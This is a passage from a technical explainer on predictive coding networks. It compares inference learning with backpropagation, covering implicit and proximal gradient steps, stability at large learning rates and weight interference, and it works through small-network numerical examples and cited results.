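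Different examples in a batch may require different weights. If a weight's input is 1 for two examples, but the required output is 2 for one and 4 for the other, no single value of the weight fits both. The exact result therefore holds for single examples, and averaging the updates over a mini-batch leaves some of the error.

### Why the update can ignore the inference phase

The target activities depend on the weights, because inference would have settled elsewhere if the weights had been different. The updates above treat the targets as constants, which looks like a mistake in the calculus. The full derivative of the equilibrium energy, the energy left at the end of inference, has two terms:

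$$\frac{dF}{dW} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial W} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial \hat h}\,\frac{\partial \hat h}{\partial W}$$

The first term is the direct effect of the weights, and the second is their effect through the targets. Inference stops where the energy no longer changes with the activities, so $\partial F/\partial \hat h$ is zero and the second term disappears. Innocenti explains that this argument requires inference to have converged and both phases to minimise the same quantity. Deep equilibrium models also settle before producing an output, but they are trained on a separate loss, so they need extra computation to account for the second term.

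The small network shows how little the second term matters. Suppose the upper weight rises from 1 to 1.01. If the hidden neuron stays at 2, the energy falls from 1 to 0.98020. If the neuron settles again, it moves to about 1.995 and the energy falls to 0.98017. The plain update is therefore true gradient descent on the equilibrium energy. The equilibrium energy is a different function from the loss, with different slopes. At the starting weights, its slopes are −1 for the lower weight and −2 for the upper one, whereas both slopes of the loss are −2.

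### Updating the weights at every step

Waiting for the activities to settle takes time and requires a signal that the weights may change. *A Stable, Fast, and Fully Automatic Learning Algorithm for Predictive Coding Networks* (Salvatori, Song and colleagues, 2022) removes the wait with an algorithm called incremental predictive coding, which moves the activities by one step, immediately applies the plain weight update, and repeats. With both step sizes at 0.1, the first step moves the small network's hidden neuron to 1.2 and its weights to 1.02 and 1.216. After the second step, the neuron is at about 1.37 and the weights are at about 1.05 and 1.40. Ordinary IL would have kept both weights at 1 until the neuron was close to 2.

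Here the activities and the weights both move downhill on the same energy, so the argument about the equilibrium energy isn't needed. It also doesn't apply, because the activities haven't settled. Salvatori and colleagues base their convergence guarantee on incremental expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that improves estimates of hidden variables and model parameters in small alternating steps. The guarantee applies to training on the whole dataset at once, with the activities for every example kept from one step to the next.

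In their experiments, the incremental version clearly improved on ordinary IL in larger networks. These are their test accuracies, except for the last two rows, which show perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text (lower is better):

| Task | BP | Ordinary IL | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small network | 98.3% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, mid-sized convolutional network | 69.3% | 70.8% | 72.5% |
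| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 75.6% | 64.6% | 72.4% |
| Filling in masked words | 120 | 523 | 106 |
| Predicting the next word | 113 | 206 | 143 |

The incremental version was also easier to tune. On AlexNet, it came within ten percentage points of the best accuracy for 88 of 96 combinations of settings, compared with 26 for ordinary IL. The language models, however, were tiny, with two transformer blocks, and three of the ten incremental runs on next-word prediction failed to converge. In a small convolutional network, the incremental version's accuracy peaked at 77.5% when the layers were seven times their original width and fell to 76.1% at twenty times, while BP kept improving.

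Other results are less favourable to incremental IL. In a benchmark that van Zwol and colleagues reproduce, ordinary IL reached 88.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in a five-layer network, compared with 85.5% for the incremental version. In a nine-layer network, the incremental version did better, with 79.0% compared with 75.3%. Van Zwol and colleagues also caution that nobody has established whether IL's other advantages carry over to the incremental version.

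Whether inference learning is faster than BP depends on how one counts. Salvatori and colleagues count two sequential matrix products per weight update for inference learning, regardless of depth, and two per layer for BP. But the output error still needs many steps to reach the lowest layer. The speed advantage is plausible only when the network trains on the whole dataset at once, because the errors can then stay in place from one step to the next. With mini-batches, the error has to start again at the output for each new batch, and Salvatori and colleagues say that the advantage over BP then disappears.

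### The two updates side by side

BP and IL both compute a weight update by multiplying a postsynaptic error by a presynaptic activity, but the values of the error and the activity differ between the two methods. The comparison below assumes that inference has converged with a hard clamp and that the network applies $f$ before the weights.

| | BP | IL |
|---|---|---|
| Weight update | $\alpha\,\delta_{n+1} f(h_n)^T$ | $\alpha\,e_{n+1} f(\hat h_n)^T$ |
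| Error at the output | $y - h_N$ | $y - p_N$ |
| Error at a hidden layer | $f'(h_n) \odot W_n^T \delta_{n+1}$ | $f'(\hat h_n) \odot W_n^T e_{n+1}$ |
| Lower weight, small network | $\alpha \times 2 \times 1$ | $\alpha \times 1 \times 1$ |
| Upper weight, small network | $\alpha \times 2 \times 1$ | $\alpha \times 1 \times 2$ |

BP and IL use the same formula to pass errors from layer to layer, but BP evaluates it at the feedforward activities and IL at the target activities. IL also starts from a different output error, because inference has moved the last prediction towards the answer. In a linear network, the slopes $f'$ are all 1, so the formulas for the hidden errors are identical, but the output errors and the presynaptic activities still differ. In the small network, BP changes both weights equally, while IL changes the upper weight twice as much as the lower one.

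In *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*, Robert Rosenbaum trained a five-layer convolutional network on handwritten digits with IL and with BP. The accuracies were similar, although IL's updates did not match the gradients of the loss. Even with small step sizes and more than 100 inference steps, the updates remained substantially different from BP's in the first two layers, though they came close in the last two. A network can therefore learn this task well without following BP's gradient. On a six-layer network for CIFAR-10, however, the same algorithm failed and the loss kept growing.

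### Agreement when the targets barely move

Since the two sets of formulas differ only in which activities they use, the updates should agree when the targets are close to the feedforward values. Millidge and colleagues show that, given the same error in the layer above, a hidden layer's error under IL differs from BP's only by an amount proportional to the change in the slope $f'$ between the feedforward and the target activities. Whittington and Bogacz had already used this kind of closeness in 2017 to show that a PCN can approximate BP.

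IL and BP would agree completely if every target equalled its feedforward activity, but then all the errors and updates would be zero and nothing would be learned. Alonso and colleagues conclude that non-zero IL updates essentially never equal BP's, and that the limit in which they would match does not typically arise in practice.

The IL and BP updates can differ in size even when the errors are small. If the desired output of the small network is 1.02 instead of 3, the hidden target is 1.01 and both errors are 0.01. IL changes the weights by $0.01\alpha$ and $0.0101\alpha$, whereas BP changes both by $0.02\alpha$. The directions almost agree, but IL's step is about half as long because inference divides the error between the layers. In a network with several outputs, inference can reduce some output errors more than others, so the directions can differ too.

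The sizes do agree if the correct answer pulls on the output only weakly and the weight updates are scaled up to compensate. Leave the output free to move and multiply its loss by a small number $\beta$:

$$F = \beta L(y, \hat h_N) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\|e_n\|^2$$

In the small network, both errors then settle at $2\beta/(1+2\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.01$, each error is about 0.0196 and the hidden activity is about 1.0196. Dividing the weight updates by $\beta$ gives changes of $1.96\alpha$ and $2.00\alpha$, compared with $2\alpha$ for both under BP. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the scaled updates converge to BP's.

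### Equilibrium propagation

The same limit underlies equilibrium propagation, an algorithm that Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio published in 2017. It works with many kinds of network whose activities settle by minimising an energy, and it lets the network settle twice for each example. In the free phase, the input is fixed and the output can take any value. In the nudged phase, a small multiple $\beta$ of the loss pulls the output towards the correct answer. The weights then change according to the difference between the two resting states:

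$$\Delta W = -\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\left(\left.\frac{\partial E}{\partial W}\right|_{\text{nudged}} - \left.\frac{\partial E}{\partial W}\right|_{\text{free}}\right)$$

Here $E$ is the energy without the loss. As $\beta$ shrinks, this update approaches gradient descent on the loss.

In a PCN, $E$ is half the sum of squared errors. The errors are all zero when the output is free, so the free-phase term vanishes. This leaves $\tfrac{\alpha}{\beta}\,e_{n+1} f(\hat h_n)^T$, the scaled IL update from the small network. In a 2022 paper, Millidge, Song and others treat this common case as the "infinitesimal inference limit" and also cover contrastive Hebbian learning, an older two-phase method.

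Innocenti points out that the argument for ignoring the inference phase does not apply to equilibrium propagation, where training reduces the loss but the activities minimise a different quantity, the energy. How the weights affect the resting state therefore matters, and comparing the two phases is a way to measure this effect.

The limit of a vanishing nudge is harder to reach in a physical system than in theory. A weaker nudge changes the activity less, and dividing that change by $\beta$ also amplifies any noise in it. Inference must also run until its remaining error is small compared with the effect of the nudge. Very wide networks approach BP's gradients without a vanishing nudge.

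### Fixing the predictions

A different modification gives BP's exact updates even when the errors are large. It keeps every prediction at its feedforward value throughout inference, so that $p_n = h_n$, and also evaluates the slopes $f'$ there. A hidden layer's activity then changes by

$$\Delta \hat h_n = \epsilon\left(-(\hat h_n - h_n) + f'(h_n) \odot W_n^T e_{n+1}\right)$$

The output error stays at $y - h_N$, which is BP's error term. When the last hidden layer reaches equilibrium, its error is $f'(h_{N-1}) \odot W_{N-1}^T(y - h_N)$, which also matches BP's, as do the errors of all the layers below. If the weight update also uses the feedforward presynaptic activity, it equals BP's update.

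In the small network, the output error stays at 2 however far the hidden neuron moves. The neuron therefore settles at 3, where its own error is also 2, and both weights change by $2\alpha$. In ordinary IL, the output error shrank as the neuron moved, so the neuron stopped at 2.

*Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) extends the result beyond layered networks. A computation graph breaks a program down into elementary operations, with each intermediate value at its own node. The algorithm gives every node an error and passes the errors backwards along the graph. If several later nodes use a value, their contributions add up, as in the chain rule. The algorithm computes the predictions in a forward pass and then holds them fixed during inference. *Predictive Coding* (2021), a review by Millidge, Seth and Buckley,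 calls this the fixed prediction assumption.

They first checked the method on a formula that combined a tangent, a square root and a sine, and inference converged to the exact gradient. They then trained three kinds of network:

- A convolutional network learned to classify house numbers and the photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.
- A simple recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, learned to guess the national origin of a name from its letters.
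- An LSTM, a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory, learned to predict the next character in the works of Shakespeare.

Performance was practically indistinguishable from BP's in every case, as expected if the gradients are the same, but inference learning required much more computation. The convolutional network needed about 100 inference steps per update and the LSTM about 200, and each step took roughly as much computation as a backward pass of BP. When the number of steps was fixed at 200, the mismatch with BP's gradients grew roughly in proportion to the length of the sequence.

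### Timing the updates

The 2021 review also notes that the first update of ordinary predictive coding equals BP's, even though predictions are not held fixed. Inference starts from the feedforward activities, so the output error is at first exactly BP's. When the signal from the output reaches a hidden layer, that layer's first non-zero error is simply related to BP's error term.

In the four-weight chain from the previous section (all weights 1, input 1, desired output 3), BP's error term is 2 for every hidden neuron. With a step size of 0.1, the signal shrank to a tenth at each layer. With a step size of 1, it doesn't shrink, and each hidden neuron's first nonzero error is 2. When that error appears, the neuron below is still at its feedforward activity of 1, so a weight update made at that step changes the weight between them by $\alpha \times 2 \times 1$, as in BP. One step later, the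 neuron below has moved, and the update no longer matches BP's.

In 2020, Song and others turned this coincidence into an algorithm called zero-divergence inference learning. It updates each weight matrix only at the step when the error arrives, while the errors still travel through the old weights. It needs only about as many steps as the network has layers, so it avoids the long inference phase of the fixed-prediction method. Its drawback, as Salvatori and colleagues observe, is that each layer needs an external signal to trigger learning at a time that depends on the layer's position in the network. They describe incremental predictive coding as lying between this algorithm and ordinary IL, since it updates the weights at every step, including the one at which BP's error arrives.

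### Whether the exact versions are worth having

Rosenbaum objects that fixing the predictions leaves very little of predictive coding. He shows that the procedure is algorithmically equivalent to a direct implementation of BP, and therefore doubts that it is more biologically plausible. With a step size of 1, the first inference step gives the top hidden layer its exact BP error, the second does the same for the layer below, and so on, which makes inference the same as BP's backward pass. Smaller steps reach the same errors more slowly. A network with fixed predictions also has to store each neuron's feedforward activity while its current activity changes, which ordinary IL does not require.

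Fixed predictions also weaken the statistical interpretation of the method. Rosenbaum proves that under fixed predictions the hidden layers' precisions do not affect the weight updates. He also found in simulations that large prediction errors did not necessarily correspond to surprising features of the input, which makes it harder to identify these errors with the signals of surprise that neuroscientists look for in the cortex.

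Zahid, Guo and Fountas (2023) argue in *Predictive Coding as a Neuromorphic Alternative to Backpropagation* that the variants of predictive coding that reproduce BP's updates cannot take less time than BP. They also question how plausible these variants are and how faithful they are to the original statistical model. The variants cannot be faster because a signal has to pass down through every layer above the lowest one to give it BP's error, and each step needs a matrix product, whichever algorithm is used. Updating all layers in parallel does not shorten this path.

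Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley anticipated part of this criticism in 2020. They accept that their method is much slower on ordinary computers but call the comparison misleading for brains and specialised hardware, where all neurons could respond to local signals continuously and at once. This answers the criticism about energy use and ease of construction, but not about the time an error takes to cross the network. They concede that fifty passes back and forth would be too slow for an animal that must react quickly. They suggest the delay could be shorter in practice because the world usually changes gradually, so the brain's activity may already be near its resting point when a new input arrives. They did not test this, and their experiments drew examples in random order.

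The stronger reply is to give up exact agreement with BP. Millidge and colleagues (2022) defend ordinary IL where its updates differ from BP's, arguing that it performs competitively and does better on some tasks, such as learning from few examples. Alonso and colleagues likewise object that some of the changes needed to imitate BP are hard to reconcile with neurobiology. This defence answers the charge that predictive coding is only BP in another form, but it doesn't address IL's slower training. In Rosenbaum's digit experiment, ordinary IL with 20 inference steps took 31 seconds to train, compared with 8 seconds for BP.

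## Why an implicit gradient step tolerates large learning rates

IL's weight updates lower the loss even though they do not follow its gradient. Alonso and colleagues (2022) explain this by relating IL to implicit gradient descent, which can use very large learning rates without overshooting. The two methods update the weights identically under special conditions, but ordinary IL only approximates implicit gradient descent.

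### Explicit and implicit steps

Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights of a network and $\theta'$ for the weights after an update. BP computes the slope of the loss at the current weights and takes an explicit step:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta)$$

An implicit step uses the slope at the new weights instead:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta')$$

Here $\theta'$ appears on both sides, so computing the step requires solving for it. Toulis and Airoldi (2014), in *Asymptotic and finite-sample properties of estimators based on stochastic gradients*, trace the two kinds of step to Euler's methods for differential equations, from around 1770. Some papers on predictive coding use "implicit gradient" differently. Innocenti uses it for the weights' indirect effect on the equilibrium energy, through the target activities.

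The implicit step follows from an optimisation problem, the proximal update. Among all candidate weights $v$, the proximal update picks those that best combine a low loss with a short distance from the old weights:

$$\theta' = \arg\min_v \left( L(v) + \frac{1}{2\alpha}\|v - \theta\|^2 \right)$$

At the minimum, the gradient of the bracket is zero, so $\nabla L(\theta') + (\theta' - \theta)/\alpha = 0$. Multiplying by $\alpha$ and rearranging gives the implicit step. A larger $\alpha$ means a smaller penalty for changing the weights. Toulis and Airoldi also give a Bayesian reading, in which the old weights act as a prior and a large $\alpha$ means a weak prior.

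The old weights are themselves one of the candidates, and their penalty is zero. The winning candidate must do at least as well, so

$$L(\theta') + \frac{1}{2\alpha}\|\theta' - \theta\|^2 \le L(\theta)$$

The loss therefore cannot rise, whatever positive value $\alpha$ has. This property is unconditional stability.

The guarantee comes from the minimisation; solving the implicit equation alone is not enough, because it can have several solutions. In the small network (input 1, both weights 1, desired output 3) with $\alpha = 1$, both weights must take the same value $w$, which satisfies $w = 1 + w(3 - w^2)$. The solutions are about 1.618, −0.618 and −1. The first is the proximal update, which gives an output of 2.618 and lowers the loss from 2 to 0.07. The second gives an output of 0.382 and raises the loss to 3.43.

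### Why the explicit step has a threshold

The simplest case is a single weight whose loss is a parabola, $L(\theta) = \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\theta - \theta^*)^2$. The best value is $\theta^*$, and the curvature $\lambda$ measures how quickly the slope changes. The two kinds of step change the distance from the best value as follows:

$$\text{explicit: } \theta' - \theta^* = (1 - \alpha\lambda)(\theta - \theta^*), \qquad \text{implicit: } \theta' - \theta^* = \frac{\theta - \theta^*}{1 + \alpha\lambda}$$

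With $\alpha\lambda = 1$, the explicit step lands exactly on the minimum. With $\alpha\lambda = 2$, it lands equally far away on the other side, so repeated steps bounce back and forth forever. With $\alpha\lambda = 3$, the distance to the minimum doubles at every step. The explicit step therefore diverges once $\alpha$ exceeds $2/\lambda$. The implicit step never diverges, because it divides the distance by a number greater than 1 at every positive learning rate. It also cannot overshoot, because the descent direction at any point beyond the minimum leads back towards it, so no such point can satisfy the implicit equation.

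The implicit step is more stable, but it makes slower progress than the explicit step at small learning rates. With $\alpha\lambda = 0.5$, the explicit step leaves half of the distance to the minimum, while the implicit step leaves two thirds.

With many weights, the steepest direction limits the size of the explicit step, and the flattest direction determines how long training takes. Toulis and Airoldi analyse learning rates that shrink as $\alpha_1/n$, where $n$ counts the steps. Explicit steps are stable from the start only if $\alpha_1$ is below $2/\lambda_{\max}$, but converge quickly only if it is above $1/(2\lambda_{\min})$. If the curvatures range from 0.1 to 100, $\alpha_1$ would have to be both below 0.02 and above 5. Shrinking the learning rate eventually restores stability, but with $\alpha_1\lambda = 20$ the error grows more than 90,000-fold in the first nine steps. Implicit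 steps avoid this conflict because a large $\alpha_1$ never makes them unstable.

The difficulty is solving the implicit equation. Toulis and Airoldi show that this is cheap for models whose prediction depends on one weighted sum of the inputs, such as linear regression. The implicit step then points in the same direction as the explicit one, and only its length is unknown. For a single linear neuron with input $x$ and error $e$, the solution is

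$$\Delta w = \frac{\alpha}{1 + \alpha\|x\|^2}\, e\, x$$

As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the implicit update becomes the normalised update. A deep network multiplies the weights of several layers together, so the same shortcut doesn't work, but IL's inference phase can do the search instead.

### Activities in place of weights

If a network learns from one example at a time, the normalised update makes its new feedforward activities equal the target activities. The targets therefore determine both the new weights and the new output. By searching through possible activities, inference can also search through possible weights before changing any of them.

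Alonso and colleagues define an algorithm of this kind, proximal inference learning or IL-prox. Its inference phase minimises the proximal objective over activities, and its learning phase applies the normalised update. The objective has a simple form. The loss after the update will be $L(y, \hat h_N)$, and the normalised change to $W_{n-1}$ has squared size $\|e_n\|^2 / \|f(\hat h_{n-1})\|^2$. IL-prox therefore minimises

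$$P(\hat h) = L(y, \hat h_N) + \frac{1}{2\alpha}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\|e_n\|^2}{\|f(\hat h_{n-1})\|^2}$$

Their theorem states that IL-prox and the proximal update produce identical weights. The reason is that searching over activities never misses a better set of weights:

1. Take any candidate weights. On the current example they produce some set of activities.
2. Use these activities as targets and apply the normalised update to the old weights. The updated network has the same activities as the candidate, and so the same loss.
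3. The normalised update is the smallest change that produces these activities, so its penalty is no larger than the candidate's.
4. Every candidate therefore has a rival, reachable through the activities, that is at least as good. The best set of activities gives the proximal update.

The argument requires a non-zero signal entering every layer, as the normalised update does. It also requires the inference phase to find the global minimum of $P$, which is difficult because $P$ can have several local minima.

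The objective $P$ closely resembles IL's energy, since both contain the loss at the output and a weighted sum of squared prediction errors. Lowering the energy moves the output towards the answer while keeping the errors small, and small errors produce small weight changes. Alonso and colleagues offer this intuition for why ordinary IL behaves like the proximal update.

### Which energy weights would make them equal

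Comparing $P$ with the general energy shows that each layer's error needs the weight

$$\gamma_n = \frac{1}{\alpha\|f(\hat h_{n-1})\|^2}$$

An error adds less to the energy when the layer below is strongly active, because a smaller weight change can then correct it. These energy weights also vary with the activities during inference, so following the slope of $P$ exactly requires an additional term that favors larger activity, equivalent to a decay term with a negative sign.

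The theorem published by Alonso and colleagues gives the output layer the weight above, but it gives each hidden layer $\|f(\hat h_{n-1})\|^2$, which is the inverse and lacks the factor $\alpha$. The preprint contains the same formula. The formula appears to come from treating the normalised step sizes of neighbouring layers as equal. If they are equal, either formula gives all hidden errors the same weight, so the balance among the hidden layers is right. Otherwise, the published formula gives more weight to the errors that should have less.

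The published decay term has a similar problem. It contains the factor $1 - 2/\alpha_n^6$, where $\alpha_n$ is the layer's normalised step size, but differentiating $P$ gives −1 instead. For a presynaptic activity of 2, the published factor is −8191.

A later result supports the corrected weights. In 2023, Alonso and colleagues derived hidden-layer weights of $\alpha_{n-1}^2\|f(\hat h_{n-1})\|^2$ for fixed step sizes $\alpha_{n-1}$. Substituting the normalised step size gives $1/\|f(\hat h_{n-1})\|^2$, which matches the direct calculation apart from the common factor $1/\alpha$.

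This undermines the claim that ordinary IL becomes identical to IL-prox and the proximal update under the printed weights. Those two are still equal to each other, because their equality does not depend on the energy weights. In any case, most implementations set every energy weight to 1.

### The small network under a hard clamp

A hard clamp corresponds to an infinitely large $\alpha$. The distance penalty then only determines which weights are selected from those that give the correct output. In the small network, the two weights must multiply to 3, and the nearest such pair to (1, 1) is $(\sqrt3, \sqrt3)$. The table compares this exact answer with three versions of IL, all using the normalised update.

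| Method | Hidden target | New weights | Length of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact proximal limit | 1.732 | (1.732, 1.732) | 1.035 |
| IL, energy weights of 1 | 2 | (2, 1.5) | 1.118 |
| IL, corrected energy weights, no decay term | 1.575 | (1.575, 1.905) | 1.072 |
| IL, published energy weights, no decay term | 1 | (1, 3) | 2 |

All four produce an output of exactly 3. Ordinary IL takes a step 8% longer than necessary because it counts the two errors equally. With a hidden activity $a$, it minimises $(a-1)^2 + (3-a)^2$, whereas the proximal update minimises $(a-1)^2 + (3-a)^2/a^2$. Dividing by $a^2$ makes the upper error count for less when $a$ is above 1, so the hidden neuron moves less. The published weights perform worst here. At a large $\alpha$, the output error has almost no influence on the hidden neuron, so the upper weight has to make the whole correction.

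In larger networks, the evidence that IL approximates the proximal update is indirect. In their 2023 paper, Alonso and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 iterations, then tracked the proximal objective during inference. They used a hard clamp, energy weights of 1 and no decay term. The objective fell substantially when its $\alpha$ was large, and also for some small values.

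A large $\alpha$ makes this a weak test of how close the two updates are, because the penalty on distance almost disappears. In the small network with $\alpha = 100$, the objective starts at 2. Ordinary IL with the normalised update lowers it to about 0.006, and the exact proximal update lowers it to about 0.005. The step of length 2 would also lower it to 0.02. A large drop in the objective therefore shows that the update removes the loss, but not that the step is nearly as short as possible.

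### The learning rate as the strength of the clamp

In BP, the learning rate multiplies the weight change. In IL-prox, the normalised update fixes the size of the change once the targets are known, and $\alpha$ enters earlier, through the output target. Putting the output layer's energy weight into the formula for a soft clamp gives

$$\hat h_N = \frac{\alpha s\, y + p_N}{1 + \alpha s}, \qquad s = \|f(\hat h_{N-1})\|^2$$

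The output target always lies between the current prediction $p_N$ and the correct answer $y$, so no learning rate can move the target past $y$. In the small network with $\alpha = 1$, the hidden target is 1.618 and the output target is 2.618, the same values as in the proximal update above.

The following table shows one step from the starting weights of the small network:

| Learning rate | Output after BP | Loss after BP | Output after proximal update | Loss after proximal update |
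|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.44 | 1.22 | 1.41 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 9 | 18 | 2.62 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 441 | 95,922 | 2.96 | 0.0009 |

At the lowest rate, the two methods give nearly the same result, with BP making slightly more progress. At higher rates, BP's output explodes, while the proximal update only brings the output closer to 3. The same learning rate produces steps of different sizes in the two methods, and a proximal update at a rate of 100 does not move the weights a hundred times as far as one at a rate of 1. The version of IL-prox that Alonso and colleagues implemented still trained at a rate of 100.

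Much of this stability remains without the exact proximal objective. Suppose the energy weights are any fixed positive numbers, there is no decay term, and inference begins at the feedforward activities. All prediction errors then start at zero, so the energy initially equals the loss. If inference lowers the energy, the loss term must end at or below its starting value, because the other terms cannot be negative. After the normalised update, the network produces exactly the output target that inference reached, so the loss on that example does not rise. This is true even if inference stops early, so it applies to ordinary IL with a soft clamp and normalised updates, although these updates may be longer than the proximal ones.

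### What the guarantee does not cover

The guarantee applies only to the loss on the current example, and an update that suits one example can undo what the network learned from another. The earlier weight, with an input of 1, should produce 2 for one example and 4 for the other, so the best compromise is a weight of 3. At a very large learning rate, the proximal update keeps moving the weight back and forth between 2 and 4. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the weight ends up alternating between about 2.95 and 3.05. Toulis and Airoldi describe the same effect, in which a very large learning rate puts more weight on the latest observation and less on the earlier estimate. Noisy data therefore still require a moderate or shrinking learning rate, even though a large one doesn't make the weights explode.

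Mini-batches weaken the guarantee further. Alonso and colleagues show that if the conditions for equality hold for each example, IL on a mini-batch equals the average of the separate proximal updates. This is different from one proximal update on the average loss, and it can increase that loss. Suppose that a single weight is 1 and the batch contains two examples:

- The first has an input of 1 and a correct output of 2. Its proximal update at a very large learning rate moves the weight to 2.
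- The second has an input of 10 and a correct output of 10. The weight is already right, so its update leaves the weight at 1.

The average of the two is 1.5. The first example's loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125, but the second example's output jumps from 10 to 15, and its loss rises from 0 to 12.5. A proximal update on the whole batch would have kept the weight close to 1. Unconditional stability thus applies to learning from one example at a time. Alonso and colleagues consider this case more realistic for a brain, but most machine learning uses batches.

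### Fixed step sizes

Most IL networks use the plain update with a fixed step size, to which the 2022 theorem does not apply. The 2023 paper, whose peer-reviewed version Alonso and colleagues published the following year, extends the theorem to fixed step sizes $\alpha_n$. The conditions are again one example at a time and special energy weights, which inference recalculates at every step. For the hidden layers, the error and decay weights are

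$$\gamma_n = \alpha_{n-1}^2\|f(\hat h_{n-1})\|^2, \qquad \gamma_n^{\text{decay}} = \alpha_n^2\|e_{n+1}\|^2$$

and for the output layer the error weight is

$$\gamma_N = \alpha_{N-1}\left(\tfrac{1}{\alpha} + \|f(\hat h_{N-1})\|^2\right) - 1$$

The theorem also holds only in the limit where the last hidden layer's target equals its feedforward activity after the weights have changed. Alonso and colleagues point out that this happens when the weight updates remove the local errors completely. A fixed step size removes them completely only if it equals the normalised one. In the small network with a step size of 0.1, the hidden target is 2, but the hidden activity after the update is 1.1. The theorem therefore describes fixed step sizes close to the normalised ones better than the small step sizes that many networks use.

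The plain update can also be unstable. In the small network with a hard clamp and a learning rate of 1, it moves the weights to (2, 3), the output to 6 and the loss from 2 to 4.5. The first step raises the loss at learning rates above 0.62 for BP and above 0.85 for plain IL. IL's threshold is higher mostly because IL changes the weights less at the same learning rate.

IL's advantage becomes clearer when the weights differ in size. If the upper weight starts at 10 instead of 1, BP's threshold drops to 0.02, while plain IL's rises to about 2.0. At a learning rate of 0.5, IL would lower the loss from either starting point, but BP would lower it only when the upper weight starts at 1.

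Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz (2026), in *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding*, give a formula that accounts for this difference. In a deep linear network with a hard clamp, the equilibrium energy is

$$F^* = \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^T S^{-1} r, \qquad r = y - h_N$$

The matrix $S$ is the identity plus a term for each hidden layer that grows with the weights between that layer and the output. BP's loss has the same form as the equilibrium energy, but without $S^{-1}$. In the small network, $S = 1 + w^2$, where $w$ is the upper weight. The loss has curvature $w^2$ in the lower weight, so large steps can overshoot when $w$ is large. The equilibrium energy has curvature $w^2/(1+w^2)$, which never exceeds 1. IL therefore reduces the error signal where the output is most sensitive, even without normalised updates. This explanation is exact for linear networks and does not require IL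 to match the proximal update.

### Approximation by a curvature-corrected gradient

For small learning rates, the implicit step has an approximate formula that uses only quantities at the current weights. Let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix that records how the slope for each weight changes with every other weight. Approximating the slope at the new weights by a straight line from the current ones gives

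$$\theta' - \theta \approx -\alpha(I + \alpha H)^{-1}\nabla L(\theta)$$

*Fast Compute for ML Optimization* (2026) describes this as a single Newton step towards solving the implicit equation. The inverse matrix shortens the step most in the directions where the loss has the highest curvature. With $\alpha = 1$, it divides the step by 101 in a direction of curvature 100, but only by 1.1 in a direction of curvature 0.1.

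In the 2023 paper, Alonso and colleagues apply this formula to IL, assuming step sizes and energy weights that make IL exactly equal to an implicit step. The error in the corrected gradient then shrinks in proportion to $\alpha^2$, whereas the error in BP's gradient, as an approximation to the same step, shrinks only in proportion to $\alpha$. Both errors vanish as $\alpha$ approaches zero, which agrees with the earlier finding that IL and BP converge when the targets barely move. Alonso and colleagues suggest that IL's sensitivity to curvature explains why it often reduces the loss faster than BP and takes a more direct path. This explanation holds only to the extent that IL approximates the implicit step, and the theorem assumes that it does so perfectly.

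Unlike the exact proximal update, the corrected gradient is not unconditionally stable. At the starting weights of the small network, the loss has no curvature in the direction of the gradient, so the correction has no effect. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the corrected gradient and BP both give weights of 1.2, while the exact update gives 1.189. With $\alpha = 1$, the corrected gradient gives weights of 3 and a loss of 18. If the desired output were 4, the curvature in that direction would be −1, and at $\alpha = 1$ the correction would divide by zero. The exact update avoids these problems because it accounts for how the curvature changes as the weights change.

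*Understanding Predictive Coding as an Adaptive Trust-Region Method* (2023) also attributes IL's behaviour to curvature, but does not equate IL with the proximal update. A trust-region method limits each step to the area where its approximation of the loss is reliable, and here the shape of that area adapts to second-order (curvature) information. The two accounts are compatible, since penalising distance and limiting it have similar effects, but they measure distance differently. The proximal update counts a change of a given size equally in every weight, while in the trust-region account the measure can depend on the state of the network. The trust-region account is closer to how IL with energy weights of 1 behaves in the small network, where IL moves the lower weight twice as far as the upper one, although the shortest step would move both equally.

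## How simultaneous weight changes help or hinder one another

The proximal account treats all of a network's weights as one list, but there is another reason why IL tolerates larger learning rates, which involves the separate layers. BP calculates each layer's weight change for the activity that the layer currently receives. The layers below change their weights at the same time, so the same network input will produce different activity next time. IL instead calculates the change for the activity that the layers below are learning to produce.

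In the small network (input 1, both weights 1, desired output 3), suppose each layer corrects its whole error in one step. Under BP, both neurons have an error term of 2 and both weights receive an activity of 1, so both weights rise from 1 to 3. Either change alone would produce the desired output of 3, but together they produce 9. IL's normalised update moves the weights to 2 and 1.5. Alone, these changes would produce outputs of 2 and 1.5, but together they produce 3. The survey *Brain-inspired Computational Intelligence via Predictive Coding* (2023) calls it "weight interference" when updates don't account for one another, and attributes less stable training to it.

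### The overlap between old and new activity

Let $h'_n$ be the feedforward activity of layer $n$ after the weight update, for the same input. The new activity of the next layer is the new weights applied to $f(h'_n)$:

$$\text{BP: } h'_{n+1} = W_n f(h'_n) + \alpha\left[f(h_n)^T f(h'_n)\right]\delta_{n+1}$$

$$\text{IL: } h'_{n+1} = W_n f(h'_n) + \alpha\left[f(\hat h_n)^T f(h'_n)\right]e_{n+1}$$

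The first term is what the old weights would have produced from the new activity. The second is the contribution of the weight change. Its square bracket is a single number, the overlap between the presynaptic activity used in the update and the presynaptic activity that arrives afterwards. If the overlap is positive, the weight change moves the next layer in the intended direction. If it is zero, the weight change has no effect, and if it is negative, the weight change moves the layer in the opposite direction.

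Under BP, the overlap is between the old activity and the new, so any change in the layers below alters it, and larger learning rates alter it more. IL instead depends on the overlap between the target activity and the new activity, which the changes below are meant to bring together. With normalised updates on a single example, the two activities become identical.

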